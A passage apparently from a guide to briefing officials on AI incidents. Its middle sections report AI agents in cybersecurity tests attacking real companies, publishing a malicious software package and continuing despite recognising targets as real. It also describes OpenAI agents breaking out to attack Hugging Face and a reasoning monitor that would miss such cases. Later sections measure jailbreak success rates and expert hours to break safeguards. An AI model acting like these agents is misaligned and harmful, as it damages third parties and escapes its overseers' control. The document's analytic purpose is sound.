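Toma and Bell then tried two aids, one that placed programmes side by side and one that combined several features of a programme's impact into a single figure. The aids raised the officials' elasticity by 0.20, after which they valued a programme a little over 40% more when its impact doubled. That is a large improvement from a change of layout, but officials still responded far less than the difference in impact would justify. Experience doesn't seem to remove the difficulty either. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers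 to impact?* notes that officials who reported more experience with evaluations were no more sensitive to impact.

In *What policymakers want* (2026), Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos studied which facts influence officials. In November 2025 they showed 1,713 American local government employees pairs of imaginary programmes, each described by 15 facts that the researchers varied at random. Officials were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomised experiment, the strongest method in the study, raised that likelihood by only 2.2 points over evidence from a focus group, a difference that chance could explain. Raising the sample from 20 people to 5,000 added 3.2 points, and favourable rather than unfavourable politics added 8.9.

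The officials also thought programmes with large effects had better evidence behind them, even when the method was the same. Psychologists call this a halo effect, and it could easily occur with AI, since a frightening demonstration may make the testing behind it look more careful than it was.

Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and 2.5% of the participants held elected office. The researchers cite earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Vivalt and Coville, which suggests that local relevance and similar considerations can matter as much to policymakers as a study's rigour. Someone who has to run a programme needs to know whether the council will support it, and a minister has similar questions about closing a helpline, so these priorities need not be a sign of carelessness.

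The numbers in AI evidence often have no obvious unit. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) gives the example of an "11% hallucination rate", a figure for how often a model makes things up. It rarely comes with an explanation of what the 11% is a share of, or for which users. Schwartz and Waters argue for a new testing programme and report no experiment on officials, but their complaint also applies to attack success rates. Neither of the experiments on officials involved AI or an emergency, so the advice below combines findings about hurried students with findings about officials evaluating social programmes.

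### How much to say and in what order

No experiment here gives an ideal number of points. The students with 15 seconds opened boxes about half as often as they did without a limit, so a briefer with six points should be prepared for the official to miss some. But Spohn and colleagues found in pilot studies that officials made much the same choices from tables with more than 20 facts as from tables with fewer than ten. Extra facts may do little harm when there is time to read them, but in a hurried conversation the official may remember the wrong ones. A reasonable working limit is the decision and three facts that could change it, with everything else in a written note, though the choice of three is a judgement.

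The briefer should start with the decision, then give the bad news on whatever the official cares about most, since a hurried listener will be looking for it. The briefer should repeat the decision at the end, because there is no way to know whether the minister will be focused or distracted that night. In *Making judgments in a two sequence cue environment* (2009), consumers judging a product gave more weight to the first piece of information when they could concentrate, but to the last when something distracted them.

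If a phone call interrupts the briefing, it is better to go back to the decision the official must make than to resume where the briefing stopped. *Effect of interruption on the decision-making process* found that people partly restarted a choice after an interruption and needed more time and information to finish it.

The briefer can usually leave out facts that apply equally to every option, such as the general point that every AI model can be broken. Five studies by Dhar and Nowlis, in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, support the idea that hurried people deciding whether to choose now or wait put more emphasis on what is unique to each option.

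A technical distinction is too fine for the briefing if the official would do the same thing either way. Engineers need to know whether the first or the second safety classifier missed an attack, but that probably won't affect tonight's decision. If a distinction could change the decision, the briefer should express it as a consequence or a comparison, since that kind of help worked for the officials in Toma and Bell's study. For example, instead of saying "The jailbreak is narrow," which needs a definition, the briefer could say "It gets the model to help with breaking into computers but not with making weapons."

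Doubts about the evidence need particular care because officials gave little weight to the method, even when it had its own row in a table, and a striking result led them to rate it more highly. A caveat is therefore more likely to influence them in the same sentence as the finding than in a paragraph near the end, though these experiments did not test that directly.

### A paragraph rewritten

Here is how a technical team might report the jailbreak in the helpline example. The text and its figures are invented.

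> Testers found a way to get the model to help with cyberattacks it would normally refuse, using a single message. It worked in 34 of 200 attempts (17%), and the success rate rose to 41% with five resamples. It rarely worked on the biological and chemical test sets, which is evidence against a universal bypass. The input classifier caught few of the affected requests, but the output classifier still caught some of the responses. We have searched 60% of the past week's logs and found 12 accounts with matching patterns, 3 of which we could not link to authorised testers. We do not yet know how much more this helps attackers than other public models do. We are testing a classifier update that we expect to be ready in about 48 hours, though it will probably flag more harmless requests by mistake.

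The minister, who has until nine, could hear this instead:

> You need to decide by nine whether to cut off the model until the company repairs it, probably in two days. People can get past its safeguards and get help breaking into computers, and at least three accounts that the company can't identify appear to have done so this week. If you leave the model on, this can continue. You could cut off only the public, which keeps the health helpline open, or cut off everyone, which closes it. We haven't yet checked whether other public models give the same help. If they do, cutting this one off will achieve much less.

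The minister's version leaves out the success rates because the jailbreak already seems to have worked outside the laboratory. "At least" replaces the 60%, which the minister would otherwise have to interpret. The new version also drops the two classifiers and adds the helpline, which a briefer working only from the technical paragraph would have missed. Spohn and colleagues found the same kind of gap when they used an AI model to classify nearly 16,000 research documents. About 88% described the evaluation method, but only about 30% gave the cost of the programme.

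The regulator's version would include much of what the minister's leaves out. She would want the success rates, to ask whether the company's pre-release tests should have found the jailbreak. She would also want to know why the company had not searched the other 40% of the logs.

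## Writing the first report while the cause is unknown

A spoken briefing needs a written note to support it, and the first version usually has to go out before anyone knows what caused the failure. Officials will act on this report and repeat it to others. Much of it will soon be out of date, so the briefer has to make clear which parts are likely to remain accurate.

A sound first report has five parts: what the team observed, what it infers, what it doesn't know, what it has done, and when the next update will come. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used much the same order in August 2026, after agents in one of its tests had tried to attack outsiders. In its *Incident Report*, the institute promised to explain "what we found, what it means, and the actions now underway". According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026),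 it also acknowledged that its researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a very short version later that month. It said it had done an initial scan of its own tests, currently had no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them, and would share more "soon". A reader can tell how far the search had gone and that the answer might change. But nobody can plan around "soon". A specific time, such as "tomorrow at 10am", is better, and the briefer should keep to it even if there is nothing new to report.

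### Marking observation and inference

The simplest method is to label every sentence as an observation or an inference. An observation is something another person could confirm from a record, such as a server log or a line the model wrote. Everything else is an inference, however obvious it seems, and the briefer should give the evidence for it.

Any statement about what a model believed, wanted or realised is an inference, because nobody can look these things up. "So" and "because" also need checking, since they claim a cause. In "the test computer had internet access, so the model attacked a real company", both facts may be on record, but the causal link between them isn't.

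Counts and statements about harm need the same care. "We found three cases" is safer than "there were three cases", which assumes that the search missed nothing. For harm, Willison (2026) quotes a good example from AISI's technical report: "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted".

### What Anthropic reported on July 30

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. On July 23, Anthropic began searching its own test records and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By July 24 it had found three cases of its own. It notified the three affected organisations on July 27, though it had reached only two of them when it published its findings on July 30.

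Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. All three incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model attacks a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of data. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The models also ran without the classifiers that protect the public versions.

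Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target that shared its name with a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company, extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. It continued the attack even though its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real.

Claude Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. In the hour or so before PyPI removed the package, 15 real systems ran it. One was a security company's scanner, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.

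The third model, which Anthropic used only for internal research, couldn't reach its target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic judged all this to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning it thought the fault lay mostly in how people had set up the tests. The harness is the software that runs a model during a test. In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want.

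The post had some of the marks of a good first report. Anthropic dated its actions, gave the size of its search, promised updates and acknowledged that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour. But it also wrote, as plain fact, that Claude "believed" the package registry was part of the simulation. It had observed only that Claude wrote this. With each sentence marked, the passage might have read:

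> We observed that Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and that 15 real systems ran it. It wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Early in the run, it also wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. We infer, mainly from what it wrote, that it may have believed PyPI was simulated, but we have not tested this.

Retellings also lost the distinction between OpenAI's models, which had broken out of a closed environment, and Anthropic's, which had used a connection that was open by mistake. Axios corrected its article *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to say that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape". Good Morning America nevertheless reported that the company said its models "had escaped". By August 10, Democrats in the House of Representatives were writing to both companies to ask how their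 systems had got out (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic had explained the open connection early on but left the direct contrast with OpenAI for a list at the end. The contrast belonged in the opening sentence, which could have read, "The test computers were connected to the internet by mistake, and the models did not break out."

### What the wider searches found

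Anthropic's count of incidents changed first. To work quickly, the company had used an AI agent to pick out the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR. The runs included a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. In July the company had dated the earliest incidents to April.

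Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and published the results on September 9. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others "of similar or worse severity". That qualification matters to officials because it leaves room for lesser incidents.

Early accounts of the Hugging Face incident suggested that one or two agents were involved, but Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 attacked the company over six days. The larger figure comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Some of the confusion may have come from counting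 models instead of agents. Good Morning America had reported that a "pair" of OpenAI's models escaped, but one model can run as hundreds of agents at once. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

### How edited evidence changed the diagnosis

Anthropic's explanation was already changing in August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It also included a list that would have helped officials in July, of what the company didn't know, including how far the models had worked out that they were on the real internet.

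By September 9 Anthropic had tested whether Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated. If so, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often. The researchers cut off the saved transcript at a chosen step and edited the evidence the model saw. In some versions they added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, and in others signs of a fake one. They then let the model continue from there many times and counted how often it still acted outside the test environment.

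One version of the experiment started at the step where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the malicious package. When Mythos 5 saw signs of a real system, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of runs, up from about 11%. But it went ahead in roughly 45% of runs whichever evidence it saw.

The model's behavior clearly changed only when it was told outright that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet. After reading that, it never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Its view of the situation therefore did affect its actions once there was no room for doubt, but when there was some doubt, it could write that the target might well be real and still continue.

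A second experiment tested how the model had interpreted the evidence. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each response from the outside systems without the rest of the transcript. The copies classified 79% of the responses as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model's output clearly stated that a system was real at only three points, about 1% of its actions.

The model also seemed less likely to stop the longer it kept going. When researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, it stopped immediately in 90% of runs. If it had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%.

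Anthropic now attributes the incidents to "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and "recklessness", in which it keeps pursuing a task even when that could do harm. It did not find that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading. Anthropic still thinks the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments, so the July account of the operational failure is still correct, but Anthropic was wrong to treat that failure as most of the explanation.

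Anthropic conceded that it had been too confident about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was Claude's own account. Automated monitoring can fail in the same way. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it relied on the model's reasoning and classed the environment as simulated.

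Later testing also weakened one of the more reassuring parts of the July post. The research model had stopped on its own, and Anthropic suggested, while cautioning that there were few cases, that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. When Anthropic re-ran that model from the point where it had stopped, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The original observation was accurate, but a single run can't show how often a model would do the same again.

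| July 30 statement | Kind | Position after September 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 real systems ran the package | Observation | Unchanged |
| Anthropic found three cases, the earliest from April | Observation, limited by the search | Four cases, the earliest from January |
| Claude believed the registry was simulated | Inference from its own words | Anthropic considers the claim too strong |
| The newest model stopped when it saw the target was real | Observation of one run | True, but rare in re-runs |
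| Mainly an operational failure | Inference | Operational failure, biased reasoning and recklessness |

The new diagnosis is better supported than the old one, but it is still an inference. The re-runs begin partway through a transcript, so the model may partly be continuing the bad behaviour already there. Another Claude model simulated the outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. Tools that try to read a model's internal state found only weak signs of doubt about what it was writing.

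Not all outsiders share Anthropic's current emphasis. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one supplier built all four tests and calls the affair a problem in the evaluation supply chain. The AISI incident is evidence against blaming the supplier alone. In that incident, a different tester had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

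Newer models behave better in Anthropic's simulations, but the reason is disputed. In one reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether improvements of this kind come from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. A briefer should therefore tell an official that newer models "did this less often in simulated tests", without giving a cause.

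METR may settle some of this. Anthropic signed an agreement in September giving METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, but METR had published no findings on the four incidents by early December. Its other recent work on the company covers other topics. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from a company document, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

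### Too early and too late

Anthropic explained in September that its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents promptly. That is reasonable, since it published only a week after opening the review, which was too little time for most of the later experiments. The victims also needed to know, because the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed nothing and some of the break-ins were already three months old.

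But Anthropic didn't need to know the cause to disclose the incidents promptly. It had stopped its tests on July 23, before it had identified all three cases, and the victims could change their passwords without knowing what Claude had believed. The company could have published the same facts on the same day and listed the model's share of the blame as unknown. AISI did roughly that when it published a week after detecting its own incident and left open what the agents had understood.

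A premature diagnosis can do harm because it suggests a remedy. An official who hears "operational failure" will ask about test environments, while one who hears "recklessness" may also ask who is using the model. That question mattered for Mythos 5 because trusted organisations were already using it without the usual cyber safeguards.

In October, officials complained instead that they had been told too late. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". The White House also objected to the late notice.

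The officials had a strong case. Anthropic considered the impact minimal, and the tip was eventually marked as spam, but the police were better placed to judge whether a false lead had wasted anyone's time. To check, they only needed Anthropic to tell them which message its model had sent, on what date, and that it was false. Anthropic could have done that without knowing why the model had sent it.

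The company can fairly answer that large searches turn up millions of suspicious entries, and that staff must confirm an incident before they call the police. This justifies some delay after discovery but doesn't excuse slow discovery, which would have delayed even the fastest first report. Discovering incidents sooner requires better monitoring.

The July and October complaints are compatible because they concern different kinds of statement. A briefer can send confirmed observations to the people affected immediately and to officials the same day, and hold back the explanation until it has been tested.

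### The deadlines

The legal deadlines, as of December 5, 2026, leave time for a short factual report but rarely for a full diagnosis.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |
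| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Signed, and due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

The White House's October demand for earlier notice adds political pressure. Although the demand is not legislation, what happened in June gives developers reason to take it seriously.

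Under all three sets of rules, the time allowed for reporting begins when the developer learns of an incident or of its model's part in it. If a break-in goes unnoticed from April to July, those months don't count. The rules encourage fast reporting but do little to speed up detection, and slow detection was half of the Philadelphia police's complaint.

The reporting rules also cover fewer incidents than an official might expect. California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so Anthropic's July cases probably fell outside it. Under the EU code, Anthropic would have had until July 29, the day before it published, to report a serious cybersecurity breach it identified on July 24. But the AI Act largely exempts testing before a model reaches the market, so the company could argue that it had no duty to report.

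Neither California's rules nor the EU code requires a developer to guess at the cause in a first report. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The EU code calls for updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

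### A specimen and its correction

In this invented case, a county uses an AI agent to sort benefit claims. The briefer is writing to the state official who oversees the system.

A first report, sent at 4pm on a Tuesday, might read: "We don't yet know the cause. Between 9am and 1pm today, the AI agent that sorts benefit claims sent 212 people letters saying their payments had stopped. Its instructions do not allow it to send letters. Payment records at 3pm showed that nobody's payments had stopped. Last night's software update may have given the agent access to the mail system, but our only evidence is the timing. We have searched only today's log, so we don't know whether it sent letters earlier. We also don't know whether the four other counties using this agent have the same problem. We switched the agent off at 1:10pm. Staff are phoning everyone who got a letter and had reached 60 people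 by 3:30pm. The decision for you tonight is whether to tell the other counties to switch theirs off. We will send the next update at 10am tomorrow, even if we have nothing new."

A correction should start with what was wrong, because people may already have acted on it. Anthropic's September post did set its old claim beside the new one and admit the mistake, but only after more than a dozen paragraphs. The county's briefer puts the errors first:

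> This is a correction, issued Thursday at 4pm, to Tuesday's first report. We were wrong to suggest that Monday night's update had given the agent access to the mail system. The mail log shows that the agent sent its first letter eleven days before the update. We still don't know why it started sending letters, but reversing the update will not fix this. If you told the other counties that the update was to blame, we ask that you correct that today. The 212 letters we reported was the correct number for Tuesday, but we had searched only one day's log and missed 31 earlier letters. We have now found 243 in total, and staff have phoned all 31 people who were sent the earlier letters. It is still true that nobody's payments have stopped and that the agent is off. We will send the next update tomorrow at 10am.

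## Turning robustness tests into numbers an official can use

A report on a jailbreak often includes a test result such as "1% of attempts got through", and the official will want to know whether that is good or bad. That depends on who made the attempts, how many more an attacker could make, and what counted as getting through. Briefers mostly rely on four measures: attack success rate, hours of expert effort, breaks found in a fixed amount of testing, and how often the safeguards now block a known technique.

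### Attack success rate

Attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test that get past the safeguards. Developers often publish the opposite figure, the share that fail. In OpenAI's tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement against the attacks OpenAI chose to include.

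An average like this can hide a serious weakness. Suppose testers try ten kinds of attack 100 times each, and one kind works 80 times while the rest never work. The overall attack success rate is 8%, but an attacker who knows which kind to use will succeed 80% of the time. Real results are uneven too. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a trial in which MLCommons, a group that develops shared AI benchmarks, used a standard set of attacks on 39 text models. Safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average, but the same tactic could work well on one model and badly on another. A briefer should give the success rate of the best attack along with the average.

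Rates from different testers are rarely comparable. VentureBeat compared published results on attacks that hide instructions in material a model reads. Anthropic reported stopping 96% of these attacks when its model was using tools, while Fujitsu found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20% of those it tried. The two companies used different attacks and different measures, so a minister could not choose a supplier by comparing 4% with 20%.

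A successful attempt may also be less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because some jailbreaks make the model perform worse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly, but only 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that had got past older safeguards.

### Small percentages and repeated attempts

A 1% attack success rate means that the safeguards nearly always hold against a single attempt, but an official may assume that they also hold against repeated attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after about 300.

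Attempts are rarely independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It overstates the danger when someone keeps sending the same request. In the extreme case, 1% of requests always get through and the rest never do, so 100 repeats of one request have a 1% chance of success, the same as a single try. The developer may also notice the failures and close the account.

Skilled attackers, however, learn from each refusal and borrow methods that have worked for others, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed. For them, 63% is probably too low. Once a method works they can also use it again, so the first success matters much more than the average success rate. A briefer can use the formula to explain why 1% isn't negligible, but shouldn't present 63% as a forecast.

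### Hours of expert effort

Evaluators also measure how long specialists need to break a safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in both. It took them 10 minutes of work on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, roughly 40 times as long.

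Part of that difference arose because the experts broke the first model with a publicly known weakness but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. Effort also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute put the effort needed at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

More recent figures mostly concern cyberattacks:

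- GPT-5.5 (April 2026): the jailbreak that the institute found in six hours worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including long tasks for agents, according to The Decoder.
- Claude Fable 5 (June 2026): the institute found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days, according to Anthropic's model card, which CNAS cites.
- GPT-5.6 (July 2026): the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some of them within hours. This comes from a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security vendor, which notes that the testers had extensive privileged access.

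These figures don't form a trend, because developers defend some subjects much more heavily than others. The drop from seven hours for biology in 2025 to six hours for cyberattacks in 2026 doesn't show that safeguards got weaker.

A minister may hear "experts broke it in seven hours" as a disaster, even though an engineer would see a great improvement on 10 minutes. The briefer should add that the institute's staff do this for a living and that they expect a novice to take far longer. But the seven hours were spent finding the jailbreak, and anyone who obtains a copy can use it without repeating that work. The figure also counts hours of labor, so several experts working together might finish sooner.

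Total hours for larger testing programmes are estimates. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic estimated the hours testers spent from usage logs, then adjusted the figure to match what testers said in a survey. The researchers warn that this may overstate the effort. If so, the safeguards are easier to break than they appear.

### Breaks found in a fixed budget

A report that testers found one break means little to an official who doesn't know how hard they looked. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives both the number of breaks and the amount of testing for four versions of Anthropic's safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it got detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions, and as universal if it got them for all eight.

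| Version | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Breaks per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Combined classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The production version has the best record, but its lead over the two middle versions depends on a single break. If it were as weak as the combined classifier, testers would still have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one break in 198,000 independent attempts. If it were as weak as the previous generation, the chance would have been about 12%. Anthropic also changed the questions and the rewards between some rounds, and the four versions protected different models. The improvement is plausible, but these counts alone can't establish it.

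The zero for the two-stage system also needs qualifying, because experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### When testers find nothing

If every attack in a test fails, the result limits how weak the safeguard can be. Suppose the true success rate of attacks is *p* and testers make *n* independent attempts. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common convention is to find the value of *p* that makes this chance 5% and treat anything higher as unlikely. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper limit on *p* is about 3/*n*.

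By the statistical rule of three, an attack that fails in all 300 test attempts could still have a success rate as high as 1%. At that rate, an attacker would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 tries.

For the production version in the table, testers found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, so the upper limit is about 1 in 66,000 attempts. The same calculation works for time. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours, which gives an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 580 hours or so. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in about a week and a half. "Less than 1 in 66,000" sounds close to impossible, while a week and a half for ten people sounds like something a criminal group could afford. Both come from the same test, so a briefer who gives only one has already influenced the decision. (The true rate could also be far below either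 limit.)

Even the upper limit assumes that the attempts were independent. The testers made about one attempt every 32 seconds of work, so many were probably small variations on the same idea. If they amounted to only 2,000 different ideas (an invented number), the upper limit would rise from 1 in 66,000 to about 1 in 670.

The rule also holds only if future attackers resemble the testers. The people in Anthropic's programme used the methods they had at the time. In February 2026, a month after Anthropic published the result, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 198,000 attempts set no reliable limit for an attacker with that technique, and more attempts of the same kind wouldn't change that.

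A clean result applies only to the failure the testers were looking for. For Fable 5, Anthropic reported no universal jailbreak, yet the institute had found some kind of jailbreak within hours. Both can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. An official who heard only Anthropic's report might reasonably have believed that nobody had got past the safeguards.

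OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is about tests of the model's own behaviour, but it applies equally to jailbreak tests. A briefer can usually avoid overstating such results by saying who tested the model, how long they had and what they failed to find.

### Share of a known technique now blocked

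After repairing a safeguard, a developer can retry the reported jailbreak and count how often it fails. Anthropic's figure of "over 99%" for the repaired Fable 5 is this kind of measure. It helps an official decide whether the reported jailbreak still works, but it covers only that technique, and even an altered version may succeed more often.

If a repair blocks 99% of attempts and the rest get through at random, someone who can try 100 times still has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The briefer should find out whether the successful attempts are random and whether they produce anything dangerous. Anthropic says the few answers its new classifier lets through are not detailed enough to help an attacker.

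Ideally, someone other than the developer should confirm the figure. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. In that position, a briefer can tell a minister that the company has changed its safeguards, but cannot yet say that the changes fixed the problem.

### Why most alarms can be false

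Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests in a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its safety classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 1% of flagged requests are harmful, far fewer than most people would expect.

- The classifier flags 99 of the 100 harmful requests.
- It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests.
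- That makes 10,098 flags, of which 99 are right, or about one in 102.

The classifier works well, but the 1% of harmless requests it flags still far outnumber all the harmful ones. The share of requests that are harmful is the base rate, which people tend to overlook. A minister who hears that the system flagged 10,000 requests yesterday may imagine 10,000 attackers. If he orders the company to suspend every flagged user, and each request came from a different person, he will cut off 101 innocent users for every guilty one.

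Catching more harmful requests would hardly change this, since even a classifier that caught all 100 would be right only once in 101 flags. Reducing false positives would help much more. Anthropic's production classifiers refused about 0.05% of real traffic, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++*. If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests instead of 1%, about one flag in six would be right.

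The base rate can also change quickly. If an attack raised the number of harmful requests to 10,000 in a million, half of the original classifier's flags would be right. Since nobody knows the true number, the briefer should work out the share of correct flags for a low guess and a high one.

It also helps to check what "flagged" means. In Anthropic's production system, a first classifier sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second one for a closer look, and the second lets nearly all of it through. For every million requests, "flagged" could therefore mean the 55,000 sent to the second classifier or the 500 it blocks.

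### Why counts work better than percentages

Psychologists call counts like those in the example natural frequencies. They all come from one population, so they already include the base rate. "The classifier flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests" is a natural frequency. "It flags 1 in every 100 harmless requests" looks similar but is a percentage in another form, and the listener still has to work out how many harmless requests there are.

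*Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 2003) compared percentages with natural frequencies in a study of 127 advanced law students and 27 professional jurists in Germany. Participants read two realistic criminal case files, one in each format, in which an expert reported a DNA match, the rarity of the DNA profile and the laboratory's error rates. They then judged how likely it was that the person who matched really had the profile, and that the sample came from that person.

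Only one student and a few of the jurists worked out the right answers from percentages, compared with about 40% to 50% of the students and 70% to 75% of the jurists when they were given natural frequencies. Guilty verdicts were also 50% to 100% more common when people saw percentages, although the evidence was otherwise identical. However, participants spent an average of an hour and 35 minutes on the task, far longer than a minister would have.

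Later research confirms the advantage but suggests it is smaller. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined twenty years of experiments. On average, 4% of people solved such problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, according to *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018). Weber and colleagues found that many people who still failed had turned the counts back into percentages and then got lost in the calculation.

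Natural frequencies also seem to help when people have less time. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015) gave 440 business students and executives seven minutes for two problems. They got 19.7% of the answers right with percentages and 38.8% with natural frequencies. *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* (Binder, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) timed 111 medical students without setting a limit. The share of correct answers rose from 6% with percentages to 42% with natural frequencies, and to 60% when a branching diagram showed the counts. The typical time for a correct answer fell from ten minutes to just over four, and to just under three with the diagram.

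Three minutes is still a long time in a crisis call, and many people in these experiments got the answer wrong even with counts. The briefer should therefore do the calculation in advance and tell the official the result, "about one flag in 102 is a real attack", with the counts ready in case he asks where the number came from.

Asking officials whether the figures are clear won't reveal whether they have misunderstood them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests* (2023), almost nobody interpreted the results correctly from percentages, while almost 30% did from natural frequencies. Yet people rated the two formats about equally useful.

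Counts aren't always the better choice. Gigerenzer discusses a 2011 study that concluded natural frequencies were not the best way to explain a treatment's benefits and harms. He attributes its disagreement with other research to different definitions of the term. The evidence for natural frequencies is strongest where people must combine an error rate with a base rate, as with the classifier's flags. A simple comparison, such as 59% of requests refused before and 91.5% now, can probably stay in percentages.

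### One result in two sentences

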